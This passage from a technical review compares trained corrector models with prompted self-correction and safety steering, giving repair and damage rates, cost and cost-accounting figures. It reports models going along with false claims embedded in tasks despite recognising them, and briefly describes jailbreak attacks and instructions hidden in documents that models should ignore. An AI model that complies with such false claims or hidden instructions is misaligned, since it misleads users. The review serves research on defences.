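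InT trains on the replacement step and on the correct steps before it, but not on the error or the rest of the solution. Yang and colleagues tested this choice on the same 235 problems, after fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning:

| Text that counts towards the loss | Problems solved at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and replacement | 202 | 7.7% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.9% |
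| Correct steps, replacement and rest of the solution | 111 | 2.3% |

The main model has to write the earlier steps of a solution itself, and a replacement step doesn't help if the solution has taken a different route. A separate takeover model receives those earlier steps from the main model, so it has less need to learn them. Its training data can leave out the steps after the replacement if it hands back control after one step, but not if it finishes the answer.

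### What the data cost and leave out

| Dataset or method | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner | Roughly 14,000 human revisions and more than 20,000 by GPT-4 | Long conversations; errors typical of stronger models |
| Stream Aligner | A strong model's judgment on every sentence | The two hardest levels of MATH |
| SafeRI | Finding where each unsafe answer turns unsafe | The main model's own current failures |
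| BackPlay | Access to the main model's hidden states | Good wording that differs from the reference |
| Self-ReSET | About 150 hours of H100 GPU time per model | Failures that the guard model misses |
| InT | Reference solutions and a very large number of attempts | Tasks without a checkable answer; problems where no replacement worked |
| C2-Syn | About 250,000 machine-written answers | Harmless requests; failures of newer models |

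InT's search for hard problems may have used more compute than any other step. Yang and colleagues decided against training a process reward model partly because of the compute required, noting that one existing series of such models needed about three million solution attempts. But their own search started with more than 100,000 problems. If the model had made the full 64 or 128 attempts at each, the total would have been about seven million, although stopping at the first success would have reduced it sharply.

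Most of the effort in building Aligner goes into its data. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter main model with DPO takes about 11 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and that RLHF takes about 22 times. They based the estimate on model sizes and did not include the work of writing corrections.

A new main model will make different mistakes, so some of the training data may need replacing. BackPlay's software can generate new examples from ordinary text without human help, but its detector reads the old model's hidden states, so it must be retrained. Aligner can work with a new main model immediately, though collecting examples of that model's errors would require another round of revisions.

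## Trained intervention compared with prompting

Aligner differs from ordinary prompting in two ways at once. It is separate from the main model, and its developers trained it to correct. Either property can exist without the other:

| | The main model corrects itself | A different model corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | Prompted self-correction, where an instruction asks the model to review and revise its own answer. CARE's self-criticism is an example. | GPT-4o rewrites the false sentences in Mistral 7B's answers. |
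| By training | Reinforcement learning teaches the main model to delete its own harmful text. | Aligner and Self-Correct rewrite the main model's answers. |

Comparing cells in the same row shows the effect of using a separate model, and comparing cells in the same column shows the effect of training. Aligner and prompted self-correction differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which one made the difference. Campbell and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training when they compared their harm correctors with the same Granite models given only a prompt, and they found little difference.

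The case for training a separate model rests on three premises. First, models overlook errors in their own text. Second, a model is no better placed than another model to judge whether its own answers are right, so another model can do the job without loss. Third, training adds something that prompting does not.

### Whether models overlook their own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, when the user stated that 1 + 1 = 3, the model explained that the answer was 2, but when the statement was in its own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

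The "blind spot" measures the gap between the two conditions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 solutions with mistakes that language models had made. The blind spot is the relative drop in correct answers when an error is in the model's own reply instead of a user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics it was 97%, meaning the model got about 3 problems right with the error in its own reply for every 100 it got right with the error in a user's message.

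However, the models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, which they could therefore have caught in their own output. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a corrector would need to know something that the main model does not.

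Fixing the blind spot also doesn't require a second model. The same model corrected the error when it appeared in a user's message, so a developer could paste the draft into a new conversation with that model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error was even simpler, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. But every test case contained an error, so the experiment didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

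Training also shrank the blind spot, by 76.0% when Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned a general tendency to correct itself.

Ordinary training data contains few examples of this habit. In five common instruction datasets, the median example had none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often signal a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, so this premise is much weaker for them.

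### Whether a model knows when it is right

A model might be the best judge of its own answers, because it could have internal signs of doubt that other models can't see. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

When the predictors saw only the question, neither was better at predicting its own results. Llama 3 70B reached 77.6% accuracy in predicting itself, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% on the same task. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

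They then trained the much smaller Qwen3 8B on the past results of eight models and compared its predictions of whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct with Llama 3 70B's own confidence. Qwen3 8B's predictions were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% for Llama 3 70B's. The gap was wider on AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Qwen3 8B scored 0.849, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.584, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

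This comparison varies both separation and training, because Llama 3 70B had no training in judging its answers. Another result suggests that the training data matters. Qwen3 8B predicted its own results with 81.4% accuracy after training on its own record, and with 83.4% after training on the records of all eight models. The trained predictor had less of an advantage over the confidence of Qwen3 32B, a stronger model whose results were not in the training data. Both were right about 87% of the time.

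A prompt can supply some of the same information as training. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B five similar cases from Gemma 3 27B's past results and asked it to judge a new answer. Qwen3 32B was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. But its stated probabilities were less reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.119 compared with 0.029, and it took about 2.6 seconds per judgment compared with 0.125. The same method did not help Qwen3 8B.

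These results support using a separate model to decide when to intervene. They give less evidence about which model should write the correction, because recognising a wrong answer is often easier than producing the right one.

### When the request discourages correction

Some errors come from the user. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. One task was to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for other work.

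GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. Each of the eight models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims in a task that it corrected when they stood alone.

The rates in everyday use may be lower. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, and each claim could appear in up to ten versions of a task. The median number of versions needed to make a model go along with the claim was between one and four, so a claim seems to have counted as uncorrected if the model failed to correct it in even one version.

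Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error but comply anyway. In Qwen3.5 9B, the false words produced nearly identical hidden states in both conditions, and the model assigned them equally low probabilities. The identical wording may account for some of that similarity. Still, the model could identify the claims as false, since it corrected them when they stood alone.

A corrector might resist this pressure better because its only task is to correct, but the experiment did not include one. It did compare an added fact-checking instruction with two methods that edit the hidden states. The table shows how often each model corrected 134 claims that Qwen3.5 9B had earlier let pass inside a task:

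| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 39.6% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Push hidden states towards correction | 58.2% | 53.7% |
| Strengthen the model's focus on the false claim | 32.8% | 50.0% |

The instruction helped only one of the two models, while both edits helped both. One edit steered the model towards correction using a direction calculated from pairs of corrected and uncorrected requests, and the other needed no examples in advance. Neither edit involved training a model, so the results are stronger evidence of the limits of one prompt than of the value of training.

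The Qwen figures also make every method look better than it is, because the researchers chose claims on which Qwen scored zero. Even a push in a random direction raised its score to 10%. The effective push also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

### Training only the corrector, or both roles

If training is what matters, a developer who can change the main model might not need a separate corrector. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) tested this in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*. They used a loop similar to Self-Correct's, training a model on only those of its own revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one.

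In one version, the original model always writes the first answer and only the corrector learns. In the other, the newly trained model writes both the first answer and the correction. The table shows accuracy on 500 factual questions, taking the best round of training for each figure:

| Model | What training changed | First answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Corrector only | 29.4% | 37.4% |
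| Phi-3 Mini | Both roles | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Corrector only | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Both roles | 23.6% | 23.0% |

Training only the corrector gave Phi-3 Mini most of the available improvement. Training both roles gave slightly more, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, so the correction step added little. The first answers improved even though the training loss counted only the words of the corrections. A developer who can train the main model may therefore be able to train it on corrections and then skip the correction step in use.

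No version of correction helped Qwen2.5 1.5B, possibly because the model lacked the knowledge to correct its own output. Both correctors began as copies of the model they corrected, so the experiment tested the effect of separate weights but not of separate knowledge. Choosing the best round by its test score also makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried keeping examples in which a right answer stayed right, which resemble copy examples. These did not change Phi-3 Mini's best score when only the corrector was trained. When both roles were trained, they lowered its best corrected score from 39.4% to 35.6%, though scores varied widely between runs. The researchers report overall accuracy but not separate repair and damage rates, so it is unclear whether the extra examples protected right answers.

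### What counts as a fair test of self-correction

By 2024, researchers had published conflicting results on whether prompted self-correction worked. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many tests had favoured correction. Their conditions for a fair test were roughly these:

- The correction step must not use information that would be missing in real use, such as the right answer.
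- The first answer must come from a good prompt. Otherwise, the correction prompt may only be adding instructions that the model should have had from the start.
- A claim that correction beats other methods needs a comparison at similar cost, for example with sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?", a 2024 survey, found little evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks where answers were unusually easy to check. Self-correction had worked better with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

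Later results are more favourable to prompting. For *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare prompted methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over methods and models, correction raised scores by 5.0 points on competition mathematics and 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It raised them by only 1.1 points on programming and lowered them by 1.4 points on grade-school mathematics.

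The GPQA gain probably does not meet the condition about good first answers. The average score before correction was 18.6%, but guessing would score 25% if the questions kept their usual four options. Some of the first answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong format, and any second attempt could have fixed that. The 5-point gain in competition mathematics is a more believable estimate.

Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models already correct themselves and gain little from further prompting. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model and which started with high scores and hardly improved. But QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, improved considerably on most datasets. Tie and colleagues also inferred the built-in correction from high starting scores instead of measuring it. Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot is more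 direct evidence. If a model fixes its mistakes while reasoning, both a trained corrector and a correction prompt have fewer left to fix.

### Repair and damage rates for prompts

CorrectBench also reports repair and damage rates, under different names, for two prompted methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would expose errors in its draft, answers them, and revises. RARR searches for evidence before revising, so it gets information the main model may not have.

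Rewriting every answer raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the newly spoiled answers. If the main model gets a share $a$ right, and the repair and damage rates are $r$ and $d$, this requires

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a < \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

| Method | Repair rate | Damage rate | Helps if the main model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84% |
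| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91% |

Self-Correct's limit on grade-school mathematics was about a third, so these prompted methods were useful over a much wider range. This does not show that prompting beats training, because the models and questions were very different. The wrong answers also seem to have come from several models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only corrector, so the test may partly have measured how well a strong model corrects weaker ones.

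CorrectBench includes some trained methods, but their results are hard to interpret because it lists only one starting score per dataset for methods built on four different models. A method can therefore appear to add 28 points in mathematics simply because its underlying model was already good at mathematics.

### Aligner against two prompting methods

Ji and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Aligner directly with two forms of prompted self-correction. One used the revision prompts from Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answer to follow written principles. The other, self-critique, had the model criticise its answer and then improve it. The figures are net win rates over the main model's original answers, where zero is break-even:

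| Main model | Measure | Constitutional prompts | Self-critique | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | **26.6%** | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | **26.9%** |
| Alpaca2 7B | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | **36.6%** |
| Alpaca2 7B | Harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | **58.9%** |
| Beaver 7B | Helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | **15.4%** |
| Beaver 7B | Harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | **9.0%** |
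| Llama 2 13B Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | **17.8%** |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Harmlessness | **27.4%** | 11.1% | 19.5% |

Aligner has the highest score in six of the eight rows, but it leads by less than three points in both Beaver rows and in Llama 2's helpfulness row. Aligner's scores match averages over two test sets of 700 prompts each. With 1,400 comparisons, chance alone could produce gaps that small, so those three rows are close to ties.

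When applied to GPT-4, both prompting methods beat Aligner on helpfulness, with self-critique ahead by 9 points. GPT-4 had enough knowledge to improve its own answers, while Aligner started from a much weaker model and learned partly from GPT-4's revisions. GPT-4 was also the main judge, so it may have rated its own text higher. On harmlessness, Aligner beat self-critique by nearly 12 points, so a general request for criticism evidently did not lead GPT-4 to make its answers as safe as Aligner made them.

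Constitutional prompts improved the safety of Llama 2 13B Chat by 8 points more than Aligner did, but did not make it more helpful. The model had already had extensive safety training, which the prompts may have drawn on to produce more cautious answers. Self-critique made Beaver 7B's answers more helpful but less harmless, perhaps because the model added detail to answers that should have stayed brief.

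Aligner's largest win, nearly 35 points on harmlessness, is in the Alpaca2 rows, but those rows may contain a mistake. Aligner's two scores there equal the averages in the main results for Alpaca 7B, an earlier model. Either the table has the wrong label, or it compares Aligner on one main model with prompting on another.

Across the four main models, Aligner averages 21.8% for helpfulness and self-critique averages 21.1%. For harmlessness, Aligner averages 28.6% and constitutional prompts average 17.2%, or 18.4% and 14.9% without the doubtful Alpaca2 row. Aligner's most consistent advantage was improving both helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models, whereas each prompting method made one model worse on one measure.

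The test meets Kamoi and colleagues' condition about outside information, since no method had access to a correct answer. But the original answers came from ordinary prompts, so the test doesn't show how much a safety instruction in those prompts would have helped. It also didn't include a comparison with sampling several answers and choosing the best. Two more comparisons would help distinguish the effect of training from the effect of using a separate model: prompting Llama 2 7B, Aligner's starting model, to revise each answer, and training each main model on Aligner's data to revise its own answers.

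### Safety reminders

The simplest safety prompt reminds the model to be responsible when it reads the user's request. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a reminder with a trained module that changes the main model's hidden states as it writes. The module learns recurring patterns in those states and which of them are common in harmful answers. When one of the harmful patterns appears, the module shifts the state towards the nearest harmless one. The module writes no text, so the comparison tests training against prompting but does not test a separate model that corrects the output.

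The next table covers requests that originally led to harmful answers. It also shows how each method changed the refusal rate on requests that originally led to safe answers.

| Main model and dataset | Harmful answers, no safeguard | With reminder | With trained module | Change in refusals, reminder | Change in refusals, module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, WildGuard | 87.3% | 28.9% | 30.6% | +7.6 points | +0.6 |
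| Qwen3 8B, S-Eval | 63.4% | 18.2% | 6.2% | +10.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 85.4% | 59.2% | 59.2% | +4.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, S-Eval | 76.6% | 45.0% | 11.0% | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| InternLM3 8B, WildGuard | 84.1% | 56.1% | 43.5% | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| InternLM3 8B, S-Eval | 79.5% | 52.2% | 24.9% | −8.9 | +1.2 |

A short reminder prevented about a third to three quarters of the harmful answers. The trained module did better in four cases, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. In most cases, it also changed refusals much less than the reminder did. Some of the extra refusals may have been appropriate, since the models had already refused many of these requests and some of the requests were probably harmful.

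Garg and colleagues trained the module separately for each main model and dataset and tested it on requests from the same datasets. This gave it an advantage over the reminder, which had no such preparation. They published the comparison in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025 and have only 8 billion parameters. The latest large models might follow a reminder more reliably.

### Instructions inside the reasoning

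A reasoning model may overlook an instruction in the user's message during a long chain of thought. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that writes the instruction into the reasoning itself, in the first person. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the software starts the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas," and the model continues from there.

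Inserting text at the beginning of the reasoning raised the share of answers that met every formatting instruction by 3.0 to 6.7 points across four reasoning models. Inserting it at the end of the reasoning or after words such as "wait" worked less well. The models attended more to their own reasoning than to the user's message, which could explain why the position matters.

Another test hid an unrelated instruction in a document that the model had to process. The model should have ignored it and done the main task. The table shows how often it did:

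| Main model | Ordinary prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Instruction in the reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The reminder worked better than the inserted instruction for QwQ 32B, and the two together worked best for every model. Performance on the main task hardly changed. On safety tests, inserted instructions raised refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40 percentage points. These gains required no training, so a fair test of a trained intervention model should compare it with this kind of prompt.

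### A short phrase at the right moment

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a system that combines a trained guard model with a fixed phrase. The guard model checks each step of the main model's reasoning. If a step looks unsafe, the software replaces it with "Wait, think safely", and the main model itself writes the reasoning that follows.

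The tests used attacks on models that reason about images and text. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful. The table gives averages over several models. Accuracy was measured on mathematics questions that involve images.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Suppress the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Start all reasoning with a fixed safety phrase | 31.8% | 60.9% |
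| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink did much better than the fixed opening phrase, though the two methods differed in wording as well as timing. The researchers also let three main models retry an unsafe step without SafeThink's phrase. Even the best of 20 attempts stayed below the safety threshold, while two attempts with the phrase were enough to pass it, so the phrase itself clearly mattered.

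Steering only the first one to three steps was usually enough. An attack seems to set the direction of the reasoning early, and once steering changes that direction, later steps tend to remain safe. Answers took about 4% longer with SafeThink than with the unprotected models.

"Wait, think again" did not work, although "Wait" alone had corrected most of the errors in Tsui's mathematics tests. A general prompt to reconsider may lead a model to check its calculations but not whether it should help. Ghosal and colleagues chose their phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks as the tests, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. The accuracy test does not show how often SafeThink would make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

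SafeThink uses a prompt for the repair, but a trained guard model determines when to apply it. Guan and colleagues' corrective rewriting similarly uses a trained probe to trigger a prompted rewrite. In such systems, a developer can train a model to find the problem and prompt a general-purpose model to write the correction.

### Cost, upkeep and access

| Method | Extra work for each answer | When the main model changes | Access needed |
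|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | Reading a few more words | Test the wording again | Text only |
| Prompted self-correction | At least one more answer or critique from the main model | Test the wording again | Text only |
| Instruction in the reasoning | Very little | Adapt it to the new reasoning format | Ability to write into the reasoning |
| Fixed phrase with a guard model | A safety check after each step | Test the phrase and threshold again | Ability to stop and continue the reasoning |
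| Trained corrector of whole answers | Reading and rewriting by a second model | Use it immediately, but check for new kinds of error | Text only |
| Trained module that edits hidden states | Usually little | Train it again | The main model's internal states |

Prompting takes little work to set up, but self-correction can use a lot of compute. In CorrectBench's mathematics test, ordinary answers averaged 791 tokens and 68.5% accuracy, while Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens and reached 75.0%. Ji and colleagues note that repeated criticism also fills the main model's context, although they did not measure any resulting delay.

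A small corrector uses less computation per answer than prompting a large model to revise its own. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so having a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite its answer at the same length about doubles the computation spent on writing. A 7-billion-parameter corrector adds only about 10%, plus the computation needed to read the draft, though it also requires keeping a second model in memory.

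The savings from using a trained corrector have to cover the cost of its training data. Suppose a corrector costs $50,000 to build and saves half a cent per answer compared with prompted self-correction. It would break even after 10 million answers. A large chat service might reach that number within days, but a small company might never reach it. Replacing the main model before then could also make some of the data obsolete.

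Prompts also need upkeep, because a phrase that works with one model may fail with another. For example, Chen and colleagues' fact-checking instruction helped Qwen3.5 9B but not Llama 3.1 8B. But a developer can rewrite and retest a prompt in an afternoon, while collecting new correction data may take weeks.

Limited access to a model can determine whether a developer uses prompting or a trained intervention, regardless of cost. Most commercial providers do not let developers have the model continue from edited text, which rules out inserted phrases and instructions as well as sentence-level correction. Developers also cannot access a closed model's hidden states, so they cannot add a module that edits them. They can still add a reminder, ask the model to revise its answer, or send the finished answer to another model, which may be prompted or trained.

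## Whether a small corrector can improve a stronger model

A small corrector takes less compute to run than a large model revising its own answers, but it usually contains less knowledge than the model it corrects. The argument for using one anyway is that improving an answer takes less ability than writing it. Ji and colleagues say that Aligner can focus on values because the main model has already answered the question. Similarly, a copy editor can improve a physicist's article without being able to write it, but may miss a wrong sign in an equation.

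The argument assumes that the small model can notice a flaw, knows what to put in its place and leaves good text alone. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) combines these in a formula for systems that rewrite only the claims they flag. If a share $e$ of claims is wrong at first, the share that is wrong afterwards is

$$e' = e\,(1 - s\,k) + (1-e)\,f\,b.$$

Suppose a corrector flags a share $s$ of the wrong claims and fixes a share $k$ of those, so its repair rate is $s\,k$. It also flags a share $f$ of the right claims by mistake and spoils a share $b$ of those, so its damage rate is $f\,b$. A corrector that flags 80% of the wrong claims but fixes only 10% of those has a repair rate of 8%.

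Spotting an error helps little if neither model knows the right answer. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model playing games often misread evidence it had already collected. A note stating the missed fact improved the model's next step, but five sentences of advice to check its work did not. However, a larger package of aids that included the notes brought no detectable gain across whole games.

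A corrector can also fix errors without detecting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% when it revised its answers. It may have solved some of the problems again. A small corrector that works this way must be able to solve the problem itself, so the argument that it doesn't need this ability would not apply.

### The break-even condition

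The test for prompted self-correction applies here too: rewriting every answer helps only if the main model's accuracy is below $r/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. For Self-Correct's corrector on grade-school mathematics, with rates of about 17% and 35%, that limit is about 33%. If both rates stayed fixed, it would have these effects on other main models:

| Main model alone | After correcting every answer |
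|---|---|
| 9% | 21% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 90% | 60% |

The condition becomes much stricter as the main model improves. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate when the main model is 75% accurate, and more than 19 times when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a corrector that spoils more than about 5% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

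Reitich applies this accounting to a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected at most nine wrong answers, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 4% to 9% of the right answers.

We can use the same reasoning to choose which drafts to correct. If a trigger estimates that a draft is wrong with probability $m$, correcting it is worthwhile when $m$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$. For Self-Correct's corrector, this threshold is 67%.

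Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, built this rule into a system that answers questions about company accounts. The system predicts what share of the required facts a draft has missed or got wrong. If the share is below the break-even point, the draft stays as it is. Otherwise the model receives a specific check, a pointer to the relevant passage and a limit on what it may change. The first two columns below give rates per required fact, and the break-even points follow from them:

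| Method | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and revise every draft | 8.1% | 6.7% | 55% |
| Selective, limited repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 87% |

In tests of the separate parts, the pointer and the limit on edits contributed most. The same model wrote and repaired each answer, so the experiment does not test whether a weak corrector can improve a strong model, but it shows that a developer can change both rates considerably without changing the model.

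### Why the rates change with the main model

A corrector will probably fix a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, because those errors are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model that was 94% accurate fixed 16.7% of its own errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors, but the DeepSeek model made so few errors that its repair rate is imprecise.

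A stronger model could raise the damage rate, because more of its right answers are to problems that the corrector cannot check, or lower it, because its reasoning may be clearer and therefore easier to copy.

Reitich had two models exchange worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% and Mistral solved 34.6%. When Llama solved the problems again after reading Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones.

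With the roles reversed, Mistral was in effect a weak corrector rewriting a strong model's solutions. It reached 85.2%, 1.4 points above Llama alone. The difference is seven problems, which could be chance. Still, Mistral must have kept most of Llama's right answers, including many it could not have produced itself. A weak corrector can therefore introduce far fewer errors than its own accuracy would suggest.

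A corrector's performance also depends on what information it has. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that corrected their own speech transcripts from the text alone altered 13% to 32% of the error-free ones. When they also had the recording, they altered 1% to 3%. Some of these changes affected only spelling, and two of the three test sets had few error-free transcripts. But extra information can make a corrector worse. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of 357 working programs when it revised them without an aid, and 100 when Reitich gave it one written by Mistral.

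### Self-Correct on GPT-3

Welleck and colleagues tested their 1.3-billion-parameter corrector on GPT-3, which has roughly 175 billion parameters, and on a later version trained to follow instructions. They had trained the corrector only on GPT-Neo's drafts. In these mathematics tests it rewrote only wrong answers, so it could not make a correct answer wrong.

The repair rates in the next table follow from the published accuracies. The last column gives the highest damage rate at which applying the corrector to every answer would not lower accuracy.

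| Test and main model | Alone | Wrong answers corrected | Repair rate | Highest tolerable damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic datasets, GPT-Neo | 49.0% | 78.2% | 57% | 60% |
| Four arithmetic datasets, GPT-3 | 46.7% | 80.0% | 62% | 71% |
| Four arithmetic datasets, GPT-3 Instruct | 84.9% | 90.9% | 40% | 7% |
| GSM8K, GPT-Neo | 8.6% | 24.2% | 17% | Any |
| GSM8K, GPT-3 | 7.0% | 24.3% | 19% | Any |
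| GSM8K, GPT-3 Instruct | 36.8% | 45.0% | 13% | 22% |

The small corrector could repair a much larger model's errors. It repaired nearly the same share of errors for GPT-Neo and the original GPT-3, which were about equally accurate, but a smaller share for the more accurate GPT-3 Instruct. The larger model's size alone was therefore not the obstacle. Training a new corrector on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts raised the repair rate for that model to 52% on the four datasets, but only to 14% on GSM8K.

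With GPT-Neo, the corrector turned about 10% of right answers into wrong ones on the four datasets and 35% on GSM8K. At those rates, rewriting every GPT-3 Instruct answer would have lowered its accuracy by about 2 points on the four datasets and 4.5 points on GSM8K. The published gains therefore depend on knowing which answers are wrong.

Some repairs may also have fixed the form of an answer rather than its reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined small and mid-sized models that revised their own answers, and found that accuracy changed almost entirely because of changes in whether software could extract an answer from the text. In Self-Correct's tests, a program that failed to run counted as wrong, so repairing a minor coding error would have counted as solving the problem.

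Toxic text was easier to correct, because removing an insult requires no knowledge that the larger model lacks. A corrector based on GPT-2 Large rewrote every output from three larger models and cut their toxicity scores from 0.18–0.38 to 0.02–0.03. The final scores were nearly the same for all three models, which suggests that they depended mostly on the corrector.

### Aligner on GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B

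Aligner rewrites every answer, so its results include any damage. The table gives the net win rates of three sizes of Aligner over the original answers of two strong main models:

| Measure | GPT-4, 2B | GPT-4, 7B | GPT-4, 13B | Llama 2 70B, 2B | Llama 2 70B, 7B | Llama 2 70B, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 26.0% | 27.7% | 42.6% | 86.7% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.3% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 47.9% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
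| Helpfulness, BeaverTails | 8.0% | 18.6% | 33.9% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | 12.5% | 16.3% | 25.1% | 21.3% | −6.6% | 6.3% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | 28.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 29.2% | 28.0% | 20.1% | 7.2% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Truthfulness | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

Most of the scores are gains, but BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each had 700 prompts, so chance could explain a score within about 7 points of zero. The loss of 6.6% and most of Llama 2's gains in harmlessness fall within that range. Llama 2 had already received extensive safety training, which left less to improve.

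A larger corrector improved the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers more than a smaller one did, but improved their harmlessness less. The smallest corrector improved Llama 2's answers the most on both helpfulness tests. These differences may not be due to size alone, because the 2-billion-parameter Aligner began as a Gemma model and the other two began as Llama 2 models.

Ji and colleagues also compared corrected small models with uncorrected large ones. They report that Llama 2 7B with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner did better than Llama 2 13B, which has about as many parameters as the two combined. Llama 2 13B with the 13-billion-parameter Aligner did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B.

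### How much of the gain is knowledge

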